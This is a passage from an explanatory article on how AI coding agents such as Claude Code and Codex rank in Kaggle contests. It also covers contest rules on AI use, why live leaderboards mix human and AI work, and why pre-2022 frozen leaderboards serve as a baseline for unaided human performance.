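| Animals in camera-trap photographs (practice) | 573 | 51 (20) | 20 (11) |
| Flu vaccination (practice) | 2,277 | 251 (251) | 297 (297) |
| Children's literacy recordings (prizes) | 37 | 33 (19) | 19 (12) |

Under Kaggle's medal rules, only the two entries in the photograph contest would earn medals. In the vaccination contest, Claude Code closed 93% of the gap between the organiser's example solution and the winner but missed the top 10%, because the leading scores were close together.

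The agents did worst in the contest with prize money. Claude Code's chosen entry scored below the example solution, although one of its earlier versions would have ranked 19th. The few teams that entered were probably more committed than those in the practice contests, and the audio task may also have been harder. A high rank in a practice contest, such as a Kaggle Playground, is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do in one with prize money.

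When Codex worked on the literacy contest for nine days instead of one, its best entry rose from 12th to seventh. But both agents rarely started training runs that would take more than 15 minutes, while leading human teams often train models for days.

Clark doubts that agents working alone will beat the best entrants, because those entrants can use agents too. An expert can correct an agent's mistakes while letting it do most of the programming, as darragh and Lukyanenko did.

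### What the rules allow

Rules on AI use can vary between contests. One set of contest rules from The Learning Agency allows individuals and teams to use automated machine-learning tools, such as Google AutoML, if they hold a suitable licence. ML Marathon's *Code of Conduct & Rules*, which covers a university series hosted on Kaggle, describes coding agents as "Allowed and expected". It adds that individual contests may limit hardware or datasets, or allow only models with public weights.

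These clauses treat AI as a tool that a human entrant uses. They don't create a separate category for an agent that does all the work, and a rank on an ordinary leaderboard doesn't show how much of the work a person did. Anyone comparing agents with people would need to know that for every team.

### A field that uses AI too

Jean-François Puget, whom darragh quotes on the Akkadian contest, wrote that "the era of manual competing is over on Kaggle", but that fully automated competing hadn't begun. If Puget is right, a live leaderboard from 2026 mostly compares different combinations of people and AI.

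When competing teams start using agents, an agent's rank can change without any change in its ability. Suppose an agent's entry would beat 900 of 1,000 teams that work without AI, which puts it 101st. If 400 of those 900 teams start using agents and slightly beat its score, it falls to 501st, from the edge of a bronze medal to the middle of the field. Live results from different years are therefore hard to compare, even when the contests are similar.

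Some organisers now deliberately study the combination of people and AI. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day contest in October 2025 that allowed entrants to use any AI tool. Twenty-nine teams, with 80 members in total, made successful submissions. After the contest, the organisers tested AI systems working alone with the same scoring program and estimated where each would have ranked. These ranks can help an employer decide whether to keep a person involved, because they compare AI alone with people who can use AI. They don't measure how AI compares with people who don't use it.

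A frozen leaderboard from before 2022 can show, at least roughly, how agents compare with people working without chatbots. Its teams competed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they had no chatbot to write their code or suggest a method. Most of MLE-bench's contests closed before then. Its contests from 2023 and 2024 are less reliable for this comparison because some teams may have had such help.

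Tan and colleagues warn that leaderboards include combined models that automated tools produced. The older leaderboards therefore show what people achieved without language-model agents but with some help from other automated tools.

The best argument for keeping old leaderboards, despite their faults, is that they record what people achieved without AI. Their medal thresholds are also fixed, so rivals who adopt AI can't lower a new agent's medal rate. Live contests don't have fixed thresholds, and their organisers would struggle to create a new record of unaided work online because they can't easily see what entrants are using.

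Supervised events can still compare people and AI directly. At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, a programming contest in Tokyo, OpenAI's system beat the human finalists in both divisions, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). A year earlier, an OpenAI model came second in the division for open-ended problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).
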